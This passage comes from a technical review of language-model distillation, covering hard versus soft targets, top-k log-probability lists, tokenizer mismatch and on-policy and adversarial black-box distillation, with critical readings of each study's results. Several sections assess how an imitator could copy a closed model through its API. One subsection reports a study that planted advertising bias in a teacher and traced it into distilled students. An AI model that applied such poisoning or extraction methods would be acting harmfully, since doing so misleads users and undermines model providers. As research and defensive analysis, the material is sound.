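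In the weather example, suppose the student's error over the rest of the forecast is 1.0 after *sunny*, 1.1 after *cloudy*, 1.2 after *windy* and 4.0 after *frosty*, because it predicts text about winter poorly. Weighted by the teacher's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the average error is 1.096. Subtracting this average from each error gives local risks of −0.096, 0.004, 0.104 and 2.904. The student gives *windy* 0.12 too much probability and *frosty* 0.08 too much. Multiplying each excess by its local risk gives 0.012 for *windy* and 0.232 for *frosty*, so *frosty* contributes nearly twenty times as much even though its excess is smaller.

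The risk of a prefix is the sum of its local risks over the whole vocabulary, which is 2.916 here. Prefixes with a risk above some threshold are called bridges, and the rest are called gardens. The threshold depends on the task and the model.

The paper then bounds the exposure bias. The bound averages, over the teacher's prefixes, the sum of each token's local risk times the gap between student and teacher, plus a constant times the squared total gap. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that hard targets do better at bridges, because they push the student to concentrate its probability on the token the teacher chose, and that soft targets do better at gardens, because they preserve the alternatives. A mixture can therefore have a lower bound than either.

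#### Problems with the theory

The formal definition of local risk doesn't quite capture the intuition, because it measures how badly the student imitates the teacher after a deviation, not whether the final answer is right. For example, a student might write a minus sign instead of a plus, and the teacher might continue from there with a fluent calculation of the wrong sum. If the student imitates that calculation well, the local risk is close to zero even though the final answer is wrong.

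The proof also assumes that no token has a negative local risk. But the average of the local risks, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is always zero, and the proof requires every token to have nonzero probability, so the assumption can hold only where every risk is zero. It fails in the weather example, where *sunny* has a negative risk. Using absolute values repairs the bound, and the paper's toy experiments do use them.

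The size of the constant on the squared term is a harder problem. The constant grows with the square of the answer's length and with the inverse square of the smallest probability that any token receives. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is at most 0.00002, so for answers of 1,000 tokens the constant is at least about 10¹⁵ times the largest possible loss. The exposure bias can never exceed that loss. The squared term also doesn't distinguish bridges from gardens, so a student trained to minimise this bound would copy the teacher as closely as possible everywhere, which is already the goal of training on soft targets.

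The argument that the two kinds of target complement each other also assumes that a student trained on hard targets ends up giving nearly all its probability to the token it saw. At the weather prefix, such a student would be almost certain of *sunny* because the training text happened to have *sunny* there. A student can reach that state by memorising its training text, but with enough text it would settle on a probability of 0.70 instead, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A 1B model that sees 66,000 answers twice through LoRA seems unlikely to have memorised them.

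Still, the prediction was right about the direction of the effect. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the students' predictions during training and found that hard targets gave sharper distributions, soft targets flatter ones and the mixture something in between. The teachers' sampling temperature, which isn't among the listed training settings, could explain this without bridges. If it was below 1, the text was sharper than the teachers' distributions, and training on it would make any student sharper.

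#### Does position matter?

If hard targets help because some positions need exactness, it should matter where the trainer applies them. Two of the paper's variants therefore set the soft target's weight separately at each position. One uses 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, which gives 0.30 in the weather example. The other uses the teacher's entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With the example's entropy of 0.852 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the weight is 0.08, so the hard target gets 92% of the weight even at a fairly uncertain position. This second variant still scored 25.23 on the Llama pair, compared with 16.42 for hard targets alone and 23.25 for soft targets alone, which suggests that even a small weight on the teacher's distribution can help a lot.

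Wang and colleagues tested whether the placement of hard targets matters by reversing both rules, so that hard targets went mostly to uncertain positions. On the 3B Qwen student, the confidence rule's score fell from 53.8 to 51.8 and the entropy rule's from 54.3 to 51.1, close to or slightly below the 51.9 for soft targets alone. They conclude that placement matters, but reversing a rule that puts most of its weight on the hard target puts most of it on the soft target, so the test changes the total amount of hard supervision as well as its location. Shuffling the same weights at random among positions would have changed only the location.

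Another control, entropy regularisation, suggests that placement contributes less than the total. It adjusts the spread of the student's probabilities in the same way at every position, regardless of where the bridges are.

| Pair | Soft targets | Soft targets with entropy regularisation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | 51.9 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama 8B → 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B → 1.5B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
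| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B → 1.3B | 46.8 | 47.4 | 48.0 |

Regularisation alone recovers between half and all of the mixture's gain over soft targets. Mixing in random tokens instead of the teacher's made three of the four students worse than training on soft targets alone, so the sampled token has to come from the teacher. Most students seem to need a sharper distribution overall, and the sampled token is one way to supply it.

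The evidence for exposure bias itself is better. When Wang and colleagues trained students partly on text the students had written, adding the hard target helped by only 0.4 points on the Llama pair and 0.3 on the Qwen coding pair, compared with 3.0 and 1.9 on the teacher's text. This is what we would expect if the hard target works by reducing exposure bias, since training on the students' own text already reduces it.

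Computing local risk exactly is impossible for a real language model, because it requires forcing every token at every prefix and following all the continuations. The paper instead computes it in a toy setting with 64 tokens, scripted teachers and two-layer students, covering simplified dialogue, maths and code. In all three, soft targets gave an exposure bias about three to five times as high as hard targets did (for maths, 0.148 compared with 0.032). The mixture had the lowest bias each time, but for code it barely differed from hard targets (0.0280 compared with 0.0281). Across positions with several valid choices, the teacher's confidence also ranked almost exactly as local risk did, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.97. Much of this is guaranteed by the design, because the scripts gave the teacher a probability of 0.94 to 0.98 for the main token at every high-risk position and eight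 loosely weighted choices at every flexible one. Whether a real teacher is also confident where local risk is high remains untested.

The measurements support the claims that mixing helps a little and that it does so by improving what students write on their own. The bridge and garden theory is a reasonable explanation, but the experiments on real models don't distinguish it from a general preference for sharper students.

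### Targets from a second source

When the hard token comes from a dataset written by people or by another model, soft targets add the teacher's own predictions as well as reducing noise. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Logits-Based Finetuning*, took 1.2 million worked maths solutions from existing datasets and had Llama 3.1 70B compute probabilities for its most likely tokens at each position. They added those probabilities to a 1 for the dataset's token and rescaled the result to sum to one. If the dataset has *cloudy* after the weather prefix, the target becomes 0.35 for *sunny*, 0.60 for *cloudy*, 0.04 for *windy* and 0.01 for *frosty*. The dataset's token always gets the largest share, which guards against the teacher's mistakes, such as taking a character's age in 15 years for her age now.

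The trained 1B model averages 50.24 over nine maths benchmarks, 7.28 points above the 42.96 of the model it started from, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The abstract reports this gain as an average improvement of 7.28% over earlier models trained on text, but the results don't support that description. The gain combines the effect of the soft targets with the effect of training on more than a million maths solutions. The 3B model gains about one point over its own starting model, from 63.50 to 64.48.

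Only one of their comparisons holds the data fixed. The 1B student, trained on the same 240,000 solutions each time, scored 54.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with ordinary text training and 56.1 with the combined targets. It scored 46.9 before training, so the text accounts for 7.2 points of the gain and the teacher's probabilities for 2.0. Two points is about 26 of the test's 1,319 problems, which is about what chance alone could produce in a single run.

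Li and colleagues also repeated this comparison with smaller shares of the data, and the combined targets beat text alone at every size. With a quarter of the data they beat text training on half of it, and with half they beat text training on all of it. In this setting, adding the probabilities helped at least as much as doubling the text. The agreement across sizes makes chance a less likely explanation for the two-point gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from less noise and how much from a 70B model's predictions on solutions it didn't write.

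### When soft targets hurt

In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained very small transformers to write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. Acetic acid, for example, is CC(=O)O. A string is valid only if its brackets balance, its ring markers pair up and every atom has a chemically possible number of bonds. A chemistry program can check validity. The student had 206,000 parameters and the teacher 467,000.

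With hard targets, 98.1% of the student's strings were valid, compared with 89.3% with soft targets and 91.9% with an equal mixture. The strings average roughly 38 characters, so if errors were independent, the hard-target student would make an error that invalidates a string about once in 2,000 characters and the soft-target student about once in 340. That difference is less than a quarter of a percentage point of probability per character, which would barely affect total variation, but it produced more than five times as many invalid molecules. The two students scored nearly the same (2.23 and 2.21, where lower is better) on a measure of how closely the generated molecules resemble real ones as a group, so the soft-target student had learned the general population of molecules just as well and was worse only at getting individual strings exactly right.

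This resembles Wang and colleagues' account of bridges, since almost any bracket or ring marker in a SMILES string must be exact. But the mixture performed between the two pure methods instead of beating both.

The result has several limitations. Jindal and Ju ran each of the three conditions with a single seed. The hard targets appear to be the original strings in the dataset, not the teacher's output, so the comparison is between the teacher's predictions and real molecules. Jindal and Ju also computed the soft targets at a temperature of 2, which raises a character's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A perfect student would still recover the teacher's true distribution, but an imperfect one uses much more of its capacity to fit characters with very low teacher probability. The paper has no run at temperature 1, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the higher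 temperature.

Two of Jindal and Ju's checks support the finding. A student that trained on soft targets from a teacher of its own architecture did no better (90.4% valid, from a teacher at 98.5%), so the student's size can't be the cause. In a separate run with the training data in a different order, students scored 90.3% with soft targets over three seeds and 96.7% without them on one seed. Soft targets had seemed to help in an earlier version of the experiment, but its teacher had trained with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability away from the correct token. When the researchers replaced that teacher, the benefit disappeared.

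### What the gap depends on

The three Qwen2.5 students trained with the same 7B teacher, text and recipe are the closest thing to a controlled series. The advantage of soft over hard targets was 6.4 points for the 0.5B student, 3.3 for the 1.5B student and −0.6 for the 3B student. This contradicts the theory and synthetic-data results of Xie and colleagues, in which the advantage grew as the student came closer to matching its teacher. Benchmark accuracy may partly explain the disagreement, since it measures correct answers rather than distance from the teacher. A weak student also has more basic things to learn from a limited set of answers, and noise may slow it more.

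When a 32B teacher replaced the 7B one, the same 3B student gained 1.6 points from soft targets instead of losing 0.6. This suggests that the gap between teacher and student matters as well as the student's ability, although the training text also changed because the new teacher wrote it. Across these experiments, student size, starting ability and the gap to the teacher mostly vary together, and none of the experiments changes one while holding the others fixed.

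The effect of the task is less consistent. Tasks that require exact output should favour hard targets, and the results for the molecules and the Qwen coding model fit this, but soft targets did better by two points on the DeepSeek coding model. The amount of data also differs, from 50,000 answers to more than a million, and only Li and colleagues varied it within one experiment.

An imitator limited to text can collect more of it, but none of these studies measures how much more it would need to match a student trained on soft targets. That measurement would matter most to a company deciding whether to return log-probabilities. It would require keeping the teacher and student fixed, sampling more and more text from that teacher at temperature 1, and recording when the text-only student catches up. The studies instead report gaps at a fixed amount of data, and a gap of two points could mean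 20% more text or ten times as much. The best available hint is the factor of at least two from Li and colleagues, which used text the teacher didn't write. Soft targets also slow down training, because the teacher has to run alongside the student. Wang and colleagues timed a training step at 8.30 seconds with hard targets and 14.06 with soft targets, so an imitator with a fixed amount of computing could take about 1.7 times as many steps on text alone.

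No student in these experiments has more than three billion parameters. A company copying a frontier model would probably start from a much larger model that is already skilled, and in the Qwen series the advantage of soft targets had disappeared at 3B.

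## Partial information: top-k lists and mismatched tokenizers

Most of these experiments gave the student the teacher's whole distribution at every position. APIs that return log-probabilities usually give only a short list for each generated token, and the closed model behind the API may use a different tokenizer from the student's. Both limits reduce what the student can learn from the probabilities.

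### What a short list does to the target

In the weather example, a top-2 list leaves 0.10 of the teacher's probability unassigned. The table compares the push on each of the student's logits when the trainer rescales the listed probabilities, pools the remainder in one bucket, or uses the full distribution.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push, full distribution | Push, list rescaled to sum to one | Push, remainder pooled |
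|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.100 | +0.178 | +0.100 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.100 | +0.122 | +0.100 |
| windy | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.120 | −0.200 | −0.133 |
| frosty | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.080 | −0.100 | −0.067 |

Rescaling gives the unlisted tokens zero probability, so a student that fits this target perfectly never writes *windy* or *frosty*, although the teacher writes one of them one time in ten. The student's total variation distance from the teacher always equals the missing share, which is 0.10 here. More data can't reduce this error because the target repeats it every time the prefix appears.

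Using the listed probabilities without rescaling them doesn't help. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proved that the student still ends up at the rescaled target. In the example, every push is 0.9 times the one in the rescaled column.

With pooling, the bucket holds 0.10 for the teacher and 0.30 for the student, and the logits of the listed tokens get exactly the gradient that the full distribution would give them. The bias moves to the tokens inside the bucket, because the student's probabilities determine how the gradient is divided among them. Here *windy* falls slightly too fast and *frosty* too slowly. The loss is the same whether the student ends up splitting the 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.02 or as 0.02 and 0.08.

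A third option gives the missing 0.10 to whichever token appears in the text. If the teacher wrote the text at temperature 1, this target averages 0.77, 0.22, 0.008 and 0.002 over many draws. This average is almost as far from the teacher's distribution as the rescaled target is, but it gives no token zero probability.

A different weighting removes the bias completely. The trainer can apply the soft-target loss to the listed tokens at their true probabilities, and add the hard-target loss only when the text contains an unlisted token y:

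L = −Σ(k in list) q(k) ln p(k) − [y not in list] ln p(y)

In the example, the first part is always 0.818. The second part is 1.609 when the teacher writes *windy* and 2.303 when it writes *frosty*. Its average over all draws is 0.175, which brings the total to 0.993, the same as the full soft-target loss. The noise in the push has an expected squared length of 0.099, about a fifth of the 0.463 for a hard target. Anshumann and colleagues didn't test this weighting, and it requires the API to sample at temperature 1 and report probabilities at that temperature. It otherwise needs only the teacher's text and a top-k list, so a short list could be more useful to an imitator than experiments with cruder handling suggest.

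### Random draws instead of the largest tokens

Anshumann and colleagues were limited by storage rather than by an API. They wanted to run the teacher once and save its probabilities, but the full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Instead, they sampled tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position and used each token's share of the samples as its target probability.

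Ten draws at the weather prefix might give seven *sunny*, two *cloudy* and one *frosty*, for a target of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Ten draws have an expected squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.013 for the rescaled top-2 list, so the list is usually closer at any one position. But the errors of the random draws average to zero across training, whereas keeping only the most probable tokens always gives a biased target, because an unlisted token has no chance of entering it.

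The test used students with 300 million parameters, a teacher with 3 billion, and 10 billion tokens of web text. On that kind of text, students trained without a teacher had a loss of 2.81, compared with about 2.75 for students trained on the teacher's full distributions (lower is better).

| Tokens kept per position | Largest tokens, remainder dropped | Largest tokens, remainder given to the text's token | Random draws |
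|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 3.04 | – | 2.77 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 20 to 25 | 2.82 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| 50 to 57 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 2.75 | – |
| 300 | 2.76 | – | – |

Distilling from a list of 25 tokens or fewer was worse than having no teacher when the probability outside the list was dropped. With 50 tokens, pooling that remaining probability improved the result from 2.80 to 2.77, but spreading it evenly over the vocabulary worsened it to 2.85. Random draws that kept about five different tokens per position matched the full distribution.

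Truncation did less harm to benchmark scores. In a larger run, a 3B student learned from Llama 3 8B on 100 billion tokens. Keeping only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens gave a worse loss than no teacher (2.50 compared with 2.37) but a better average across multiple benchmarks (56.6 compared with 55.6). Twelve random tokens and the full distribution both scored 57.5. Truncation may affect benchmarks less than loss because benchmarks scored on the likeliest answer depend on the order of the top tokens, which truncation preserves. It did more harm to the students' written answers, which a larger model acting as judge scored at 58.0 with the 12 most probable tokens, 60.2 with no teacher and 65.6 with 12 random tokens.

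The random method is hard to use through a text-only API, because an imitator would have to send the same prefix 50 times and take one token from each reply to collect 50 draws at one position.

### A planted bias and the top 128 tokens

In a security study, *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) compared text-only training with training on the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position. They fine-tuned a 9B Gemma 2 teacher on 10,000 examples, 25 or 50 of which contained advertisements for a fictitious company called Gibble. They then trained a 2B student on the teacher's responses to 5,000 prompts and counted how often it advertised Gibble.

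When the planted examples came from many tasks, the student advertised Gibble in 70.4% of its responses on training tasks after text-only training and 72.2% after training on logits. On tasks it hadn't seen, training on logits lowered the rate from 36.6% to 32.8%. When the planted examples all came from one task, summarising product reviews, training on logits raised the rate on that task by 4.2%, which appears to mean percentage points above the text-only rate of 66.8%.

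A gap of that size is weak evidence. Each rate comes from 500 test prompts, so the difference between two students has a standard error of about three points from test sampling alone. Retraining adds more variation. In the main text-only experiment on the same task, three runs averaged 76.9%, with a reported spread of 7.2 points.

The experiment also doesn't show whether logits make a student more capable. Chaudhari and colleagues checked accuracy on MMLU, but only to compare poisoned models with clean ones. An advertisement is unusually easy to learn from text, because a teacher that promotes Gibble in about 70% of its product summaries gives the student several hundred plain examples. That leaves little for the probabilities to add. They might add more for a skill that depends on the teacher's preferences among tokens it rarely writes.

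### When teacher and student split text differently

Matching distributions token by token requires both models to have the same token positions and vocabulary. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the number 201, which is one token for Llama 3 and three (2, 0 and 1) for Qwen3. Before this number, a Qwen teacher spreads its probability over single digits, while a Llama student also has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers.

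The usual first step is to group the tokens of both models into chunks that cover the same text. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities within a chunk gives the chunk's probability, which the student can use as a target. If the teacher splits 201 into digits and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, its probability for 201 is 0.36. But this works only for the number that appears in the text. The teacher's probability for 305 depends on what it would predict after a 3, and the text contains no such prefix. Someone with the teacher's weights can compute it, but an API's record of one answer doesn't include it.

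GOLD, an earlier loss, compares tokens that are spelled identically in both vocabularies and pairs the rest by probability rank, regardless of meaning. The student's token for 201 might therefore be compared with a punctuation mark. The matched-token part of the loss also pushes down the probability of every unmatched token, the same bias that comes from dropping the probability outside a top-k list.

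Sreenivas and colleagues measured the damage from mismatched tokenizers with a Qwen3 4B teacher and a Llama 3.2 1B student. GOLD scored 2.56% on GSM8K and averaged 35.03 over five benchmarks, compared with 10.25% and 36.63 for training on the same web text with no teacher. Their repair passes each student token's probability to the teacher tokens that spell it, mostly to the first, so the combined probability of the student's tokens beginning with 2 is matched to the teacher's probability of 2. This raised GSM8K to 15.54% and the average to 38.85. With Phi-4-mini as the teacher, whose number tokens match the student's, GOLD averaged 38.66 without the repair.

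Mapping tokens by their first piece loses detail. For example, if several numbers share the first piece "2", the mapping doesn't show which of them the teacher preferred. *ACTD* (2026) uses a similar mapping and found that the teacher's probabilities changed when converted to the student's vocabulary and back. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives algorithms for exact conversion, but they require running the teacher.

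*CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) combines chunk alignment with a pooled remainder. For the number 201, the method keeps the teacher's 2 and 0 fixed and varies the last digit, which gives probabilities for 200 to 209. All other probability goes into the remainder. The paper also tests a teacher restricted to its k most likely tokens, which is the closest experiment to an API that returns a top-k list. The teacher and student were again Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the scores are averages over five benchmarks.

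| Teacher information used with the web text | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.79 | 0% |
| Probability of the text's own tokens only | 31.92 | 37% |
| Top 16 tokens | 33.25 | 81% |
| Top 128 tokens | 33.59 | 92% |
| Full distribution | 33.84 | 100% |

The second row comes from a different method with its own loss settings, so the list isn't the only cause of its gap to the third row. Still, a list of 16 tokens, with the remaining probability pooled, kept about four-fifths of the gain even though the tokenizers differed. A Llama 3.2 3B teacher, which shares the student's tokenizer, reached only 30.99, so a stronger teacher helped more than a matching vocabulary. A larger student, Llama 3.1 8B, also benefited. With full distributions from two 14B teachers, it scored 2.2 and 4.4 points higher than with the same training without a teacher.

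### Giving the student the teacher's vocabulary

Another approach is to replace the student's tokenizer with the teacher's, after which ordinary token-level distillation works. *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) splits the same billion-token corpus with both tokenizers, then gives each token a vector based on the tokens that appear near it. Tokens shared by both vocabularies keep their parameters, and each new token starts with the parameters of the old token whose vector is most similar. Training adjusts the input and output layers first and then the whole model, for 5,000 steps in total. On average, this restored 98% of the original models' benchmark performance.

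Li, Zhang and Zong then compared token-level with text-only training on 235 million tokens, using Qwen2 7B as the teacher and two Pythia models as students. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with five.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.55 / 49.37 | 56.08 / 57.29 |
| Text written by the teacher | 49.90 / 50.58 | 57.44 / 59.62 |
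| The datasets' own answers, no teacher | 53.10 / 53.77 | 61.13 / 61.28 |
| Token-level distillation | 54.02 / 55.81 | 61.69 / 63.48 |

The paper reports a gain of 4.4% for token-level distillation over text written by the teacher, which is the average of the four gaps in the table (3.9 to 5.2 points). But the token-level students trained on the datasets' own answers as well as the teacher's distributions, while the text-only students trained on Qwen2's answers. Training on the datasets' answers with no teacher accounts for about 2.9 of the 4.4 points, which leaves about 1.4 for the distributions.

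Replacing the vocabulary can also lower scores more than the teacher's distributions raise them. With Gemma 7B as the teacher, the 1B student scored 49.88 and 51.58, below the students trained only on the datasets' answers. Gemma's vocabulary overlaps least with Pythia's (6%, compared with 27% for Qwen2), although Gemma may also have been a weaker teacher for these tasks.

### Copying a closed model with a different tokenizer

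Mismatched tokenizers are a problem only when the student learns from the teacher's log-probabilities, because the student can tokenize sampled text in its own way. Replacing the student's vocabulary with a closed teacher's requires the full vocabulary, which the provider may not publish, and the imitator would still get only a short list of log-probabilities at each position. Aligning chunks of text is more practical, since it needs only the text and log-probability of each listed token.

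Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an imitator could keep most of the benefit of full distributions if the API lists around 16 tokens. With five, it matters much more how the imitator assigns the remaining probability. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, a five-token list gave the student a worse loss than training without a teacher, but the same list closed 44% of the gap to full distributions when the remaining probability went to the token that actually appears in the text.

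Both experiments measured the benefit relative to training on human-written web text, but an imitator would otherwise train on the teacher's text. *TokAlign* does compare against training on teacher text, but it uses different text for the two methods. These studies therefore don't measure how much a top-k list adds to the same teacher's sampled text when the student has a different tokenizer.

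## Experiments in which the teacher scores the student's own text

A student that trains on its teacher's text sees only prefixes the teacher wrote, even if it gets the full distribution at every position. On-policy distillation replaces those prefixes with the student's own. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the "policy" is the model that acts and training is on-policy when the data comes from the model being trained. One round has four steps:

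1. The student answers a batch of prompts, sampling its words as it would in ordinary use.
2. The teacher processes each finished answer and computes its next-token distribution at every position, given the student's words up to that point. It generates nothing.
3. The trainer compares the two models' distributions at each position, using forward KL, reverse KL or another divergence, and adds up the results.
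4. A training step moves the student towards the teacher, and the updated student answers the next batch.

The weather example shows why this reduces exposure bias. The student writes *frosty* one time in ten and the teacher one time in fifty, so a thousand of the teacher's forecasts contain about 20 continuations after *frosty*, and a thousand of the student's contain about 100. The student also imitates the teacher worst after *frosty*, with an error of 4.0 over the rest of the forecast, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 after the other words. The student's average error is 1.096 when weighted by how often the teacher uses each word and 1.35 when weighted by how often the student does. The difference of 0.254 is the exposure bias. Training on the teacher's text minimises the first average, while on-policy distillation minimises the second, which is the student's error on its own text.

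The method is hard to use on a closed model because the teacher has to score text the student wrote. The trainer needs the teacher's weights, or a service that accepts finished text and returns probabilities for it. A teacher's transcripts show only what it writes after its own words, not what it would have written after the student's. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the text it has just generated has the same limitation, however many alternatives it lists for each token.

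Even with such a service, there is too much data to use in full. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* that one 1,000-token answer from a Qwen model involves about 150 million log-probabilities, so trainers keep only the top few at each position. Forward KL uses the teacher's most likely tokens, while reverse KL uses the student's. If two tokens are kept in the weather example, forward KL compares the models on *sunny* and *cloudy*, and reverse KL compares them on *sunny* and *windy*. The teacher's top two don't include *windy*, so reverse KL needs a service that can return the teacher's log-probabilities for tokens the trainer chooses.

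### Early methods and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Two methods, released in 2023 and published in 2024, established the approach for language models. MiniLLM, by Gu, Dong and colleagues, minimises reverse KL on text the student wrote. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, can mix the student's text with a fixed dataset and use any of several divergences. Later work built on their finding that minimising reverse KL on the student's own text reduces exposure bias compared with training on fixed text.

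The best-known comparisons from 2025 are between on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own answers, but it usually gives each answer a single score, such as whether the final result is correct. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives a separate signal for every token, so a 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 signals instead of one. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models found that on-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with roughly a tenth of the GPU hours. The same overview describes an experiment by the company Thinking Machines in which on-policy distillation matched a reinforcement learning baseline with a fraction of the compute.

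These results show that feedback on every token is efficient. They are weaker evidence of how much the teacher's probabilities add to its sampled text, because the reinforcement learning baseline learned from scores on its own answers and not from the teacher's text. The distillation signal disappears once the student matches the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning can continue as long as someone can check the answers.

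In April 2026, Patiño and colleagues reported a larger experiment in which they trained a 4B Qwen3 student on maths prompts, using either a 30B or a 235B teacher to score its answers. The student gained more than 39 points on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The 235B teacher scored almost 10 points higher than the 30B teacher, but their students finished with nearly the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student's score fell by about 10% after the fortieth training step with the larger teacher but stayed fairly stable with the smaller one. Patiño and colleagues suspect that a 4B student can't absorb everything a much larger teacher offers.

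The 39-point gain is measured from the student's starting score. The experiment did not include a student trained on the teacher's written solutions to the same prompts, so text alone might have produced some unknown part of the gain.

### On-policy training against a mixture on the teacher's text

In the main result from Wang and colleagues, training on the teacher's text with a fixed mixture of hard and soft targets beat on-policy distillation by 1.43%, and each training step took about a tenth of the time. The teacher was Qwen2.5 7B and the student was Qwen2.5 3B.

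The 1.43% is a relative gain on that one pair, where the average scores were 53.5 and 52.8, a difference of 0.7 points. On three other pairs, on-policy training beat the mixture.

| Teacher → student | Hard targets, teacher's text | Soft targets, teacher's text | Mixture, teacher's text | Soft targets, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
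| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B → 1.5B | 54.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B → 1.3B | 44.7 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 |

Applying soft targets to the student's own text instead of the teacher's raised the score by 0.9 to 4.1 points. For someone who has only the teacher's text, the relevant gap is between the first and last columns. That gap is 0.3 points for the 3B Qwen student (too small to mean much), 1.4 and 4.8 points for the two coding models, and 11.0 points for the Llama student, whose scores depend heavily on whether it learned the required answer format.

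The on-policy students may also have trained mostly on the teacher's text. Wang and colleagues followed the GKD recipe, using the student's samples only when a threshold fell below 0.3 and the teacher's text otherwise. If the threshold was drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the student trained on its own text about 30% of the time. A larger share might have widened the gap, or narrowed it if the student's weak early answers make poor training material.

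A step of on-policy training took 147.83 seconds on four A100 GPUs, compared with 15.24 seconds for the mixture, and nearly all of the difference was time the student spent generating text. A better implementation could probably remove much of this gap. A batch contained 128 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so the student generated no more than about 2,000 tokens a second. Patiño and colleagues, whose models and hardware may have differed, found that a student produced about 200 tokens a second when answering prompts one at a time and about 8,500 when answering 64 together. The time per step also leaves out the teacher's earlier work of writing the answers that the other students trained on.

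On-policy distillation took about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning in the Qwen3 comparison, and about ten times as much as training on existing text in Wang and colleagues' setup. The two figures are compatible because they use different baselines.

### A discriminator in place of the probabilities

An imitator who gets only text can approximate the second step of the algorithm if the API will continue an answer that the customer has begun. The imitator cuts the student's answer at some position, requests the teacher's next token and uses it as a hard target. The hard-target loss, averaged over the teacher's samples, equals the soft-target loss after any prefix, including one the student wrote, so this is on-policy distillation with noisier targets. It needs one request per position, which means more than 300 for an answer of ordinary length, and some providers may not let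 customers write the start of the model's answer.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper from Microsoft Research, use complete answers instead. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a second model called a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives one score D(y) to an answer y. For each prompt it trains on a pair of answers with the loss

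L = −ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If it scores the teacher's answer at 2.0 and the student's at 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If it can't tell them apart and gives both the same score, the loss is 0.69. The student meanwhile trains by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as its reward. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Both models keep training, so the discriminator always judges the student's current writing.

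The score stands in for the missing probabilities in a precise way. Suppose someone shows the discriminator two answers, a and b, one from each model. The odds that a came from the teacher are q(a)p(b) to q(b)p(a), where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a whole answer. The best possible discriminator therefore gives each answer the score

D(y) = ln(q(y)/p(y)) + a constant

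For one-word answers in the weather example, with the constant set to zero, the scores would be 0.154 for *sunny*, 0.693 for *cloudy*, −0.916 for *windy* and −1.609 for *frosty*. Each score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, the same signal that Lambert's version of on-policy distillation computes directly from the teacher. The student's average score is −0.182, the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it lowers the reverse KL.

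So text from the two models is enough in principle. In practice, the discriminator has one teacher answer per prompt, each hundreds of tokens long, and must estimate the ratio for answers it wasn't trained on. It also gives one score for a whole answer, so the student doesn't get the per-token feedback that let on-policy distillation use less compute than reinforcement learning.

### What the adversarial method achieved

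Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users and trained five students on them. The main test used 500 held-out prompts of the same kind. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the two ratings as a percentage, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

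| Student | Before training | Text-only training | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

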